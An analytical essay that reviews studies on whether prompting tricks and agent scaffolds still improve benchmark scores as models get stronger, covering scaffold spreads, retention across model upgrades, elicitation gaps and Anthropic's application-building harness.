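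Examples are a mixed case because they convey several things at once, including the desired format. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked example from GSM8K, and it scored 3.0% when a program accepted only answers in that dataset's notation. It scored 86.9% when they instead asked it afterwards to state its final number, so it could solve most of the problems but had not used the notation. With sixteen examples, its score under the notation requirement rose to 81.1%, but one example with a line of instructions did slightly better, at 83.3%.

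Worked examples in a prompt can interfere with a model's reasoning. Mathstral scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with human-written ones. With examples it had written itself, it scored 83.6%, which suggests that the unfamiliar style of the human-written examples caused the drop. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training in reasoning, gained up to 13 points from the human-written examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that even closely relevant worked examples lowered reasoning models' scores on harder tests.

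Ariel and colleagues found another way examples can do harm. Five examples with bare answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when the prompt requested a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when the researchers forced one. The examples had cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, so they had mostly stopped the models from reasoning.

A format instruction uses fewer resources and has a more specific benefit. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of the Wharton series, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times. Removing the instruction on how to phrase the answer lowered the share of questions it got right every time by 8.6 percentage points, but made no significant difference to the share it got right most of the time. The instruction therefore made the model more consistent, which matters when a program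 has to read the output. Developers can now often get this consistency from software that permits only output in a fixed structure. *The Scaffolding Audit*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a prompt that demands valid JSON, a common data format, when a setting already guarantees it. In such cases, better software replaces the instruction, whether or not the model has improved.

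Roles and tone never added much accuracy, so newer models had little gain to erase. In the ReasonLab tests, a step-by-step prompt gave a gain of 4.4 points on its own and 4.3 with "as a reliability engineer" added. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reviews mixed findings on roles, including one study in which they did not reliably improve factual answers. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you" on GPT-4o and found differences of more than 60 points on individual questions, but these went in both directions and cancelled out over the whole set. A role can still set the style of a reply, which these benchmarks don't score.

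Better reasoning can't supply facts a model lacks, such as what is in a company's private records. One of Preet's eight techniques had the model write its own background document before answering. This lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on reasoning models and did not help non-reasoning models overall. Such a document contains only what the model already knew, plus any mistakes. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), retrieving relevant material and supplying large numbers of solved examples were often the strongest methods, though no technique was best in every domain. An agent with a search tool can find many facts without the user pasting them in, but those facts still come from outside the model's weights.

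### From tricks to specification

The remaining type of technique is stating the task more clearly. The main objection to declaring prompt engineering obsolete is that users still need to do this, even though the tricks no longer work. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls such declarations a mistake and treats competent prompting as a baseline skill. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares prompting to spreadsheet modelling in the early years of the personal computer, a skill that determined how much people got out of the machine.

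The best evidence on how often models meet unstated requirements comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. It then tested prompts that stated some of the requirements and omitted the rest. The models met 41.1% of the omitted requirements almost every time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A stronger model can evidently pick up common conventions, but guessing which special cases a particular developer cares about is much harder.

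Stating requirements explicitly in the prompt also offers some protection when the model changes. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, large drops in performance were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text, because the old model provided it anyway, would have lost it while using the same prompt. New releases make this kind of instruction more useful, although they have made "think step by step" less useful.

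The objection is right, I think, about what lasts, but the evidence for it has limits.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest, o3-mini, guessed about a fifth more of the omitted requirements than Llama-3.3-70B did, so part of the gain from stating requirements may also disappear as models improve. Stating every requirement isn't a safe solution either, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as their number rose from one to 19. Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only what the model would otherwise miss, which also shortened the prompts by 43%. No study here tracked both prompting tricks and specification on the same models over time, and exam-style benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring the value of specification because each question already states the task in full.

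### Paying for the same accuracy

A prompt that no longer improves answers can still cost money and add delay, because a short instruction can produce a long response. In one MATH-500 example from Ariel and colleagues, the step-by-step answer took 218 tokens and the forced answer took 12. The extra tokens are worthwhile when the reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, as it did there. If a model has already reasoned internally, writing out the reasoning again adds tokens and delay for no measurable benefit.

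Reasoning modes can waste tokens in the same way. In the ReasonLab tests, Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 406 extra tokens per question with a small reasoning budget and scored 68.1%, the same as with no reasoning budget.

Cost also affects which old techniques are worth keeping. At October 2024 prices, GPT-4o with a few examples answered 88% of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly for about $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and a vote over five o1-preview runs reached 96% for about $500. Medprompt was therefore still worth using with GPT-4o on a $50 budget. It was not worth using with GPT-4 Turbo, the model it originally ran on, because o1-preview without Medprompt was both cheaper and more accurate.

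## Whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds

Training now provides most of the benefit that step-by-step prompts used to add, and the same may be true of scaffolds. The hypothesis is that differences in performance between scaffolds shrink as models become more capable. A model that plans, tests its work and recovers from mistakes without being prompted should do about as well in a hundred-line loop as in an elaborate product.

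To test it, a researcher runs one fixed set of scaffolds on several models and calculates the spread for each model *m*:

*D*(*m*) = highest score of *m* in any of the scaffolds − lowest score of *m* in any of them

The hypothesis predicts that the spread *D* is smaller for more capable models. A spread that is equally small for every model does not support it. The spread also differs from the scaffold gain, which can be negative. If a planning stage worsens a weak model's results and has no effect on a strong model's, the spread falls with capability while the gain rises from negative to zero.

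Nearly all the evidence on whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds comes from cross-sectional studies, which compare strong and weak models available at about the same date. Retention is a longitudinal measure, which follows the same scaffold from one model to its successor.

### A preregistered test on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction publicly before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds. The first was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the same model took turns as a planner, an actor with tools and a rater who judged the answer. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. In each scaffold, each model attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and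 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each.

The table gives the spreads in percentage points. The third column leaves out runs that a software fault ended. The last column also leaves them out and compares only the two planning scaffolds.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, faulty runs dropped | Level 2, planning scaffolds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
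| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model, had the largest spread, 28 points. It answered 56% of Level 2 questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concluded that scaffold effects differ between models but, contrary to the prediction, do not shrink as capability increases.

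The 28-point spread for Opus is a high estimate. An error code that Anthropic's software library did not recognize ended 314 runs, all of them by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Opus's spread is 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are dropped. Dropping them probably overstates the planning scaffolds' scores, because the error occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long context, and long runs tend to come from hard questions. The true spread is likely between 14 and 28 points.

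Unequal tools are a more serious problem. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so every comparison with ReAct mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Starace identifies the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as the clean one. There, the difference falls from 26.2 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, as the hypothesis predicts within the Claude family.

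Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to save money, although the registered plan had it on. Without reasoning, a model plans less on its own, and two of the scaffolds supply planning. Turning reasoning off can change how scaffolds compare. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) did so for a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 45 hard coding tasks. The model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two or three points in Claude Code and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

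The verdict also depends on the difference between gain and spread. Starace's main statistical test compared each model's gain over ReAct with Opus's gain. In that test, Haiku gained less than Opus, partly because planning everything in advance lowered Haiku's score, but the same drop widens Haiku's spread. At Level 1, the spreads in the table average 15.1 points for the two smaller Claude models and 7.4 for the three frontier models. At Level 2, they average 15.0 and 12.2, or 24.2 and 16.8 without the faulty runs. These averages mildly support the hypothesis that Starace rejected, though five models are too few for this to mean much. The experiment does establish that a strong model can still lose many points on hard questions when an evaluator picks the wrong setup.

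### Strong and weak models side by side

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of five newer models, with reasoning on, in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench for general terminal use, ALE-CLI for professional work, and 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The scaffolds were OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, the very lean PI, and an agent built from the openJiuwen framework. The spreads below come from the paper's published scores, with the models ordered from highest to lowest average score.

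| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.3 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7 | 10.3 | 6.3 |

On TUA-Bench, the two strongest models have the smallest gaps between their best and worst scaffolds, which fits the hypothesis that stronger models gain less from scaffolds. The Terminal-Bench 4 results don't fit it. Claude Opus 5 had the widest gap there, solving 57.1% of the tasks in OpenHands and 30.2% in PI. The weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had the narrowest gap, but it solved at most six of the 63 tasks in any scaffold, so its score had little room to vary. Each result comes from one scored run per task, so differences of a few points could be chance.

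Model rankings also reversed between scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30.2 in PI. Anyone who ranks models by their scores in a single scaffold, then tests whether stronger models vary less across scaffolds, may therefore start with the wrong order.

In Liu and Han's data, the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models when measured in percentage points, but this trend disappears in log-odds. They ran four models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on about 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, after excluding the hardest. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 4.7 and 9.2 points for the two weaker models, both from the Qwen family, 1.8 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the tasks, so two points are a large share of its remaining errors. In log-odds, the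 gaps are about 0.23, 0.49, 0.13 and 0.36, in the same order.

The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) is the most direct attempt to relate scaffold effects to capability. It uses solve rates that Ramp, a financial software company, published for 13 models, each run in its vendor's own scaffold and in a generic one with only a command shell. The post plots the change in solve rate from switching to the generic scaffold against each model's score on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model shown, lost 0.4 points, and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. GPT-6 Luna, which scored only 21 on the index, lost 9.8.

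This evidence points in the predicted direction, but it is weak. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses (R² = 0.304). If capability made no difference, a relationship at least this strong would still appear by chance about once in twenty times (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, at 42 and 41, but GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The models also ran in different vendor scaffolds, and an excellent scaffold would produce a large loss whatever the strength of the model. This could explain some of the pattern, since among the highlighted models the two strongest are both Anthropic's and the two with the largest losses are both OpenAI's.

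*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026), an analysis of older models, found a slope in the opposite direction. It collected 64 cases from public leaderboards in which the same model had run in two scaffolds, and the median difference in score was 15.6 points. In the 44 cases with an ability score, the difference rose by 0.24 points for each point on the ability index, or about eight points over the whole range. This slope also deserves little weight. Donahue gives no margin of error for it, and for the SWE-bench leaderboards compared each model's lowest- and highest-scoring systems, which tends to produce larger gaps for models with more entries.

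### Small differences on coding tasks

Several careful comparisons have found that changing the scaffold hardly changes the score. In February 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether its own general scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with the Triframe scaffold on GPT-5. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several rate the proposals. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

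Neither Claude Code nor Codex significantly outperformed the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. This may be partly because companies build these products for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the user further help, although there was no user.

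METR also saw no major improvement from vendor scaffolds in earlier trials, beginning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025. These results are evidence against large gains, but not evidence that gains shrink as models get stronger, because the gain over METR's scaffolds was already close to zero on the older model.

Models may have memorized some of the answers to public benchmarks. To avoid this, Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used 80 private tasks taken from a company's own software and from programming contests held after the models' training. On Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than a neutral one called deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). On GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scaffold scored 1.25 points higher than deepagents (95% interval −4.4 to +6.9). Arjmandi notes that this does not show the scaffolds to be equal, since both intervals include a useful advantage.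 The tasks are also not a random sample, because 24 of the 80 were included after the two vendors' systems disagreed on them in an earlier round.

Opus's average difference is near zero because two large, opposite differences nearly cancel out. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks from company software and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

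*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two mid-priced models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50% depending on the scaffold, and MiniMax M2.5 between 38% and 46%. Goose used the fewest tokens per solved task and OpenCode the most, with about a 40-fold difference between them.

The 40-fold figure is uncertain because Goose may report only part of the tokens it uses. Its totals average roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, although an agent normally resends its instructions and history every turn. In mini-SWE-agent, the leanest scaffold they tested, Liu and Han measured about 800 tokens for the instructions and tool descriptions alone. Arjmandi had to withdraw the cost results from an earlier version of the private-task study after counting stored tokens twice for one scaffold. Better-documented differences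 are smaller but still substantial. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in solved tasks.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares, including the low one for models, depend on what the researchers included. The choice among three models of similar strength will explain little of the variation, and so will the choice among a few well-made scaffolds.

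### Why the results disagree

The choice of baseline explains much of the conflict. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, the same model scored 77.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard figures that Donahue collected. The tasks differ too, but a vendor scaffold like Claude Code has much less to add over a loop that METR has already found to suit the model. Donahue's largest gaps also come from leaderboards that compare purpose-built scaffolds with general ones.

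A benchmark's difficulty can create or hide a trend in how much models gain from scaffolds. A benchmark hides differences between scaffolds when a model solves almost none of the problems or nearly all of them. GPT-5.5, for example, solved all 19 of Arjmandi's contest problems in both scaffolds. As models improve, a fixed benchmark goes from too hard to too easy, so the measured spread between scaffolds can rise and then fall even if the scaffold is equally useful throughout. In Starace's data without the faulty runs, Opus 4.7 had a spread of 3 points at Level 1 and 28 at Level 2, so an evaluator who used only the easier Level 1 questions would have concluded that Opus hardly needed a scaffold.

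Models from different developers also need different things from a scaffold, regardless of their strength. On GAIA's harder level, adding the planner and rater improved on ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models when faulty runs were excluded. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Li and colleagues traced some of the differences in their grid to specific behaviors. PI sets no time limit on shell commands, and 34 of its runs got stuck in a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands and did well with PI. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, and it ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs because the model kept resubmitting a malformed edit. *Pairing Matters* (2026) found that a scaffold's relative performance also depends on the model inside it when the models are small coding models.

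When context and time are tightly limited, a small change to a scaffold can make a large difference in results. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt. One version of the scaffold kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the first, and it also helped three other models without any adjustment. A larger context window could eliminate such a gain even if the model's reasoning did not improve.

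How a study grades runs that time out can change which scaffold scores higher. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed at that point. The neutral scaffold ran out of time in 32 of its 160 runs with Opus 4.8, and 11 of those 32 had already produced a correct solution. Arjmandi had originally planned to count timed-out runs as failures, which would have put the vendor scaffold about 5.6 points ahead instead of 1.25 points behind.

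Chance can also make scaffolds look different. Unusually, Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold to measure how much results vary between runs. On 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did switching scaffolds, while switching models changed 26%. On the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which would have looked like a real effect if it had been the only run.

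They used these rates to calculate the smallest difference a study is likely to detect. A study with 45 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting a 13-point difference, while one with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. Few comparisons between scaffolds include enough tasks to detect a five-point difference, let alone a change from five points to three as models improve.

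Some effects did exceed the noise in the data. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored eight or nine points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it does not continue a response that hits the length limit. That is an ordinary software limitation, and it lowered scores only with a model that writes very long responses.

### The same scaffold on successive models

A company deciding whether to keep its scaffold after an upgrade needs longitudinal evidence, which compares the scaffold's gains across successive models. Weak and strong models released at the same time can differ in size, price and developer as well as ability, and these differences may not resemble those between a model and its successor. The successor may also have been trained in its vendor's scaffold, which would raise the gain from that scaffold for reasons unrelated to general ability.

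Rudyk and colleagues made this kind of comparison for prompting techniques. Very few cases exist for whole scaffolds. The table shows four, including the SWE-bench Verified result for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Older and newer model | Scaffolds compared | Gain on older | Gain on newer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent plus tools and mini-SWE-agent | 10.4 | 7.5 | 0.72 |
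| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code and CORE-Agent | 17.8 | 24.4 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialized and general puzzle scaffolds | 20.7 | 21.4 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent | −6.7 | 14.4 | Not meaningful |

The second row comes from CORE-Bench Hard. Donahue took the scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers run. Sonnet 4 went from 28.9% in CORE-Agent to 46.7% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 from 37.8% to 62.2%. Donahue reads this as newer models getting more from Claude Code. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, however, so the gain rose from eight tasks to eleven. If the runs were independent, each gain would have a standard error of about ten points, and a rise of 6.6 would be well within chance. It is also unclear how good the baseline was. Donahue calls CORE-Agent a generic scaffold in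 one place and lists it among the benchmark-specific ones in another. The figures do make it hard to argue that Claude Code's gain was collapsing. (The 35.6 points for Opus 4.5 are larger still, but Opus is a separate and more expensive line, not the successor to Sonnet.)

The third row is the best-documented case. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether stronger models make a supplied procedure unnecessary, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores depend on how much of each game the agent completes and how few actions it needs. One scaffold used the same general instructions for any task. A specialized scaffold filed the agent's observations by level and attempt, required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted lost games automatically. It supplied no extra information about the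 rules, so a capable agent could have done all of this itself.

With both models at the "extra high" reasoning setting, switching from the general scaffold to the specialized one raised GPT-5.5 from 50.5% to 71.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 70.8% to 92.2%, a gain of about 21 percentage points for each. But GPT-5.6 Sol in the general scaffold nearly equalled GPT-5.5 in the specialized one, so the new model erased the lead that the specialized scaffold had given the old one.

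At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 8.3 points out of a possible 10.4 from the specialized scaffold, rising from 89.6% to 97.9%. The scaffold removed 42% of GPT-5.5's shortfall from 100% at the extra-high setting, 73% of GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same setting, and 79% at maximum. By that measure, the scaffold became more useful, although the small gain in points, taken alone, seems to fit the hypothesis that stronger models gain less.

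Rodionov also separately tested one part of the specialized scaffold, a script that restarts after the agent loses a game. The general instructions already told the agent to do this, but the script added 9.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol at the extra-high setting, and 2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum. The newer model still benefited from help in reliably following a rule it had been given.

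These results are averages over two or three rounds of 25 games, without margins of error. The specialized scaffold also used more tokens, so some of its gain may come from the additional computation rather than the procedure. It cost about four times as much as the general scaffold with GPT-5.5, but only 1.7 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last row comes from Liu and Han's experiment, which included a model and its replacement, though comparing them was not its aim. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode solved three fewer of the 45 hard tasks than mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 6.5 more on average, moving from last of the three scaffolds to first. The older model's figure comes from a single run of each scaffold, and on the larger set of easier tasks the two scaffolds were less than two points apart with the newer model. Still, an upgrade may change which scaffold is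 best, even when the choice of scaffold matters as much as before.

Only Rodionov's study was designed to test whether a scaffold's advantage survives a stronger model, and it covers one release. Four pairs with mostly wide margins of error cannot settle whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds. Retention was 0.72 or higher in all four, though, which counts against the simpler claim that each new model removes most of what a good scaffold adds.

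### The elicitation gap

People who test models for dangerous abilities want to know what a model could do with a skilled user, so they care about the elicitation gap, the difference between the score in their test and the score with the best known scaffold. The gap depends on which scaffold they use. On Terminal-Bench 4, an evaluator who tested Claude Opus 5 in PI would have understated its score by 27 points, while one who used OpenHands would have gotten the best score in the grid.

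Starace's ReAct loop was the default in a public toolkit for running GAIA. An evaluator who accepted that default would have understated Opus 4.7's Level 2 score by 14 to 28 points. METR's comparison suggests that the gap on its own tests is near zero, at least relative to Claude Code and Codex. A scaffold that nobody has tried might do better, so every measured gap is a minimum.

A similar figure for an earlier model may be inflated. Starace cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. The lower number is close to the score of the first of two models that Anthropic released under that name. If the forecast combined the two, much of the 29-point gap came from the newer model rather than from more elicitation.

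The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers models released up to October 2025. On SWE-bench, it compares the strongest model at each date, run in a simple ReAct agent, with the strongest agent anyone had built by then. The gap between them was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In AISI's most recent tests, the two show signs of converging.

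AISI's results track the gap over time, as a test of the hypothesis must, but both sides of the comparison change from one date to the next. The best scaffold of 2025 is a different scaffold from the best of 2024, not the same one running on a newer model. AISI leaves the cause of the convergence open. Scaffolds may really add less than before, but the benchmark may also have been close to its ceiling, or developers may not yet have had time to build good scaffolds for the latest models. AISI also notes that, historically, even the newest models in the simple agent did not match the previous generation's best agent. The best agents thus kept their lead longer than the specialized puzzle scaffold did, probably because AISI compares each new model with the best agent from many competing teams.

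## Scaffold parts that stand in for a missing ability

A scaffold can keep most of its gain after a model upgrade even if one of its parts stops helping. Developers usually have to decide about individual parts, such as whether to keep a planning stage or a rule for summarizing old messages. Whether a part stops helping depends largely on why someone added it.

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, treats every component of a scaffold as an assumption about what the model cannot do on its own. A developer who adds a required planning stage assumes that the model would otherwise start without a plan. One who adds a time limit on commands assumes that the model would otherwise wait indefinitely for a command that has frozen. If the assumption was false from the start, the component never helped. It may also become false when a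 better model arrives.

If this is right, the same scaffold should help a model that lacks some ability and do little for a model that has it. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a paper about agents that repair security flaws, partly supports this. A scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 percentage points, because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. The same scaffold lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points.

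*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes scaffold parts that compensate for a model's weakness, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, from parts that manage context or divide work into roles. The first kind tends to become unnecessary as models improve. The usefulness of the second kind doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength, since any model needs some scaffold for a task longer than its context window.

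### One coding scaffold, three models

Anthropic's scaffold for building whole applications is the best-documented example of scaffold parts becoming unnecessary one after another. In the original version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user wrote a detailed specification, one agent split it into a list of tasks, and a coding agent worked through the features one at a time.

Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up unfinished work as it neared its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The scaffold therefore used context resets, in which a fresh agent took over from a handoff note. The resets kept the project going but used extra tokens and added delay.

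Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the build as one continuous session with automatic compaction, an example of absorption. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, calling the behavior "gone" and the resets "dead weight". Anthropic's article on scaffold design adds that dead weight can hold back a model's performance, but it doesn't measure any harm from the resets.

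The version for Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator wrote the code in sprints, each covering one feature. An evaluator operated the running application through a browser, as a user would, and graded each sprint. Before a sprint began, the generator and evaluator agreed on a written list of what the finished feature had to do. If the work fell below the threshold on any criterion, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

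Opus 4.6 came out a little over ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and Rajasekaran then removed the sprints. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator stayed too, but it now checked the work at the end of the build.

| Part | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
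|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Yes | Dropped | None |
| Division of the work | One feature at a time | Sprints of one feature each | Removed |
| Planner | None; the user wrote the specification | Wrote the specification | Kept |
| Separate evaluator | None | After each sprint | At the end of the build |

Rajasekaran compared the three-agent scaffold with a single agent on Opus 4.5, asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not work because the characters on the screen did not respond to input. The scaffold's planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the finished program produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

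This is a developer's case study in which Rajasekaran made most of the judgments, trying the applications, deciding which was better and adjusting the evaluator until its verdicts matched that opinion. The article reports no repeated runs. The single agent had less than a twentieth of the budget, so the comparison does not show what it could have built with the same money. Only the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 compares two generations of the same line, because Opus 4.5 is not the successor to Sonnet 4.5.

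### Why one part at a time

Rajasekaran tried to simplify the scaffold because it was expensive. The first attempt cut it back radically and added some new ideas. The result performed worse than the original, and it was hard to tell which of the removed parts had mattered.

If a developer removes five parts, adds new material, and the application gets worse, any of those changes could be responsible. The sensible response is to put all five parts back, including any that contributed nothing. Rajasekaran then ran what amounted to an ablation, removing one component at a time and reviewing how the result changed. When the generator under-scoped its work without the planner, the missing planner was the obvious explanation.

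Testing scaffold parts by removing them one at a time can mislead a developer when two parts do the same job. In the Opus 4.5 version, the generator reviewed its own work at the end of each sprint before the evaluator did. If either check alone would catch a fault, removing only one has no effect, and a developer might conclude that neither is necessary and remove both, which would let the fault through. A careful developer would therefore test each removal and also compare the final, reduced scaffold with the original.

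Opus 4.6 came out while the scaffold was being simplified, and the article describes no run of Opus 4.5 without sprints. Perhaps Opus 4.6 took over the work that the sprints had done, as Rajasekaran believes, or perhaps Opus 4.5 could already have managed without them. The test of the new version of the scaffold also used a different request, for a music production program, and included new instructions for building AI features. The case therefore shows that Opus 4.6 could do long, coherent work without sprints, but not how much the sprints had helped earlier.

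### When a separate evaluator is worth its cost

With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the edge of what the generator could do well alone, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, the generator could reliably do many of the same tasks alone, so the evaluator only added expense on those. It still helped with the parts at the edge of the newer model's ability.

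The music program took about four hours and $124 to build. In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but noted that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline and that the synthesizer had no controls. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The generator had left these major gaps in a program meant for recording music.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task lies beyond what the current model does reliably alone. The condition can be written out. Let *p* be the chance that the model finishes the task without a serious fault, *q* the chance that the evaluator catches a fault and gets it fixed, *v* the value of fixing it and *c* the cost of the evaluation. The evaluator is worth its cost when

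(1 − *p*) × *q* × *v* > *c*

Suppose a hypothetical evaluation costs $20, catches half of all faults and saves $200 for each one it catches. On average, it saves more than it costs only if the model fails more than one time in five. A new model has a higher success rate, *p*, on familiar tasks, so the expected saving shrinks. Harder tasks lower *p* and increase the saving again.

The value of *q* also depends on the developer. Claude was a poor evaluator in early runs. It identified real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. Even so, making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

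*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes an experiment by Naresh Jain that fits the condition well. Agents had to build a web service that passed 178 tests they never saw. The scaffold supplied precise specifications with worked examples and a procedure for checking the service against them. GPT-6 Sol passed in all ten attempts both with and without the scaffold, but the scaffold raised the cost per attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model passed in three of ten attempts without the scaffold and in all ten with it.

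Ten passes do not prove that GPT-6 Sol never fails, since a model that failed one time in twenty would pass ten in a row about 60% of the time. In an ordinary service, a failure rate that low might not justify paying six and a half times as much, but it might in one that handles payments.

### Freehand and the case for removing rules

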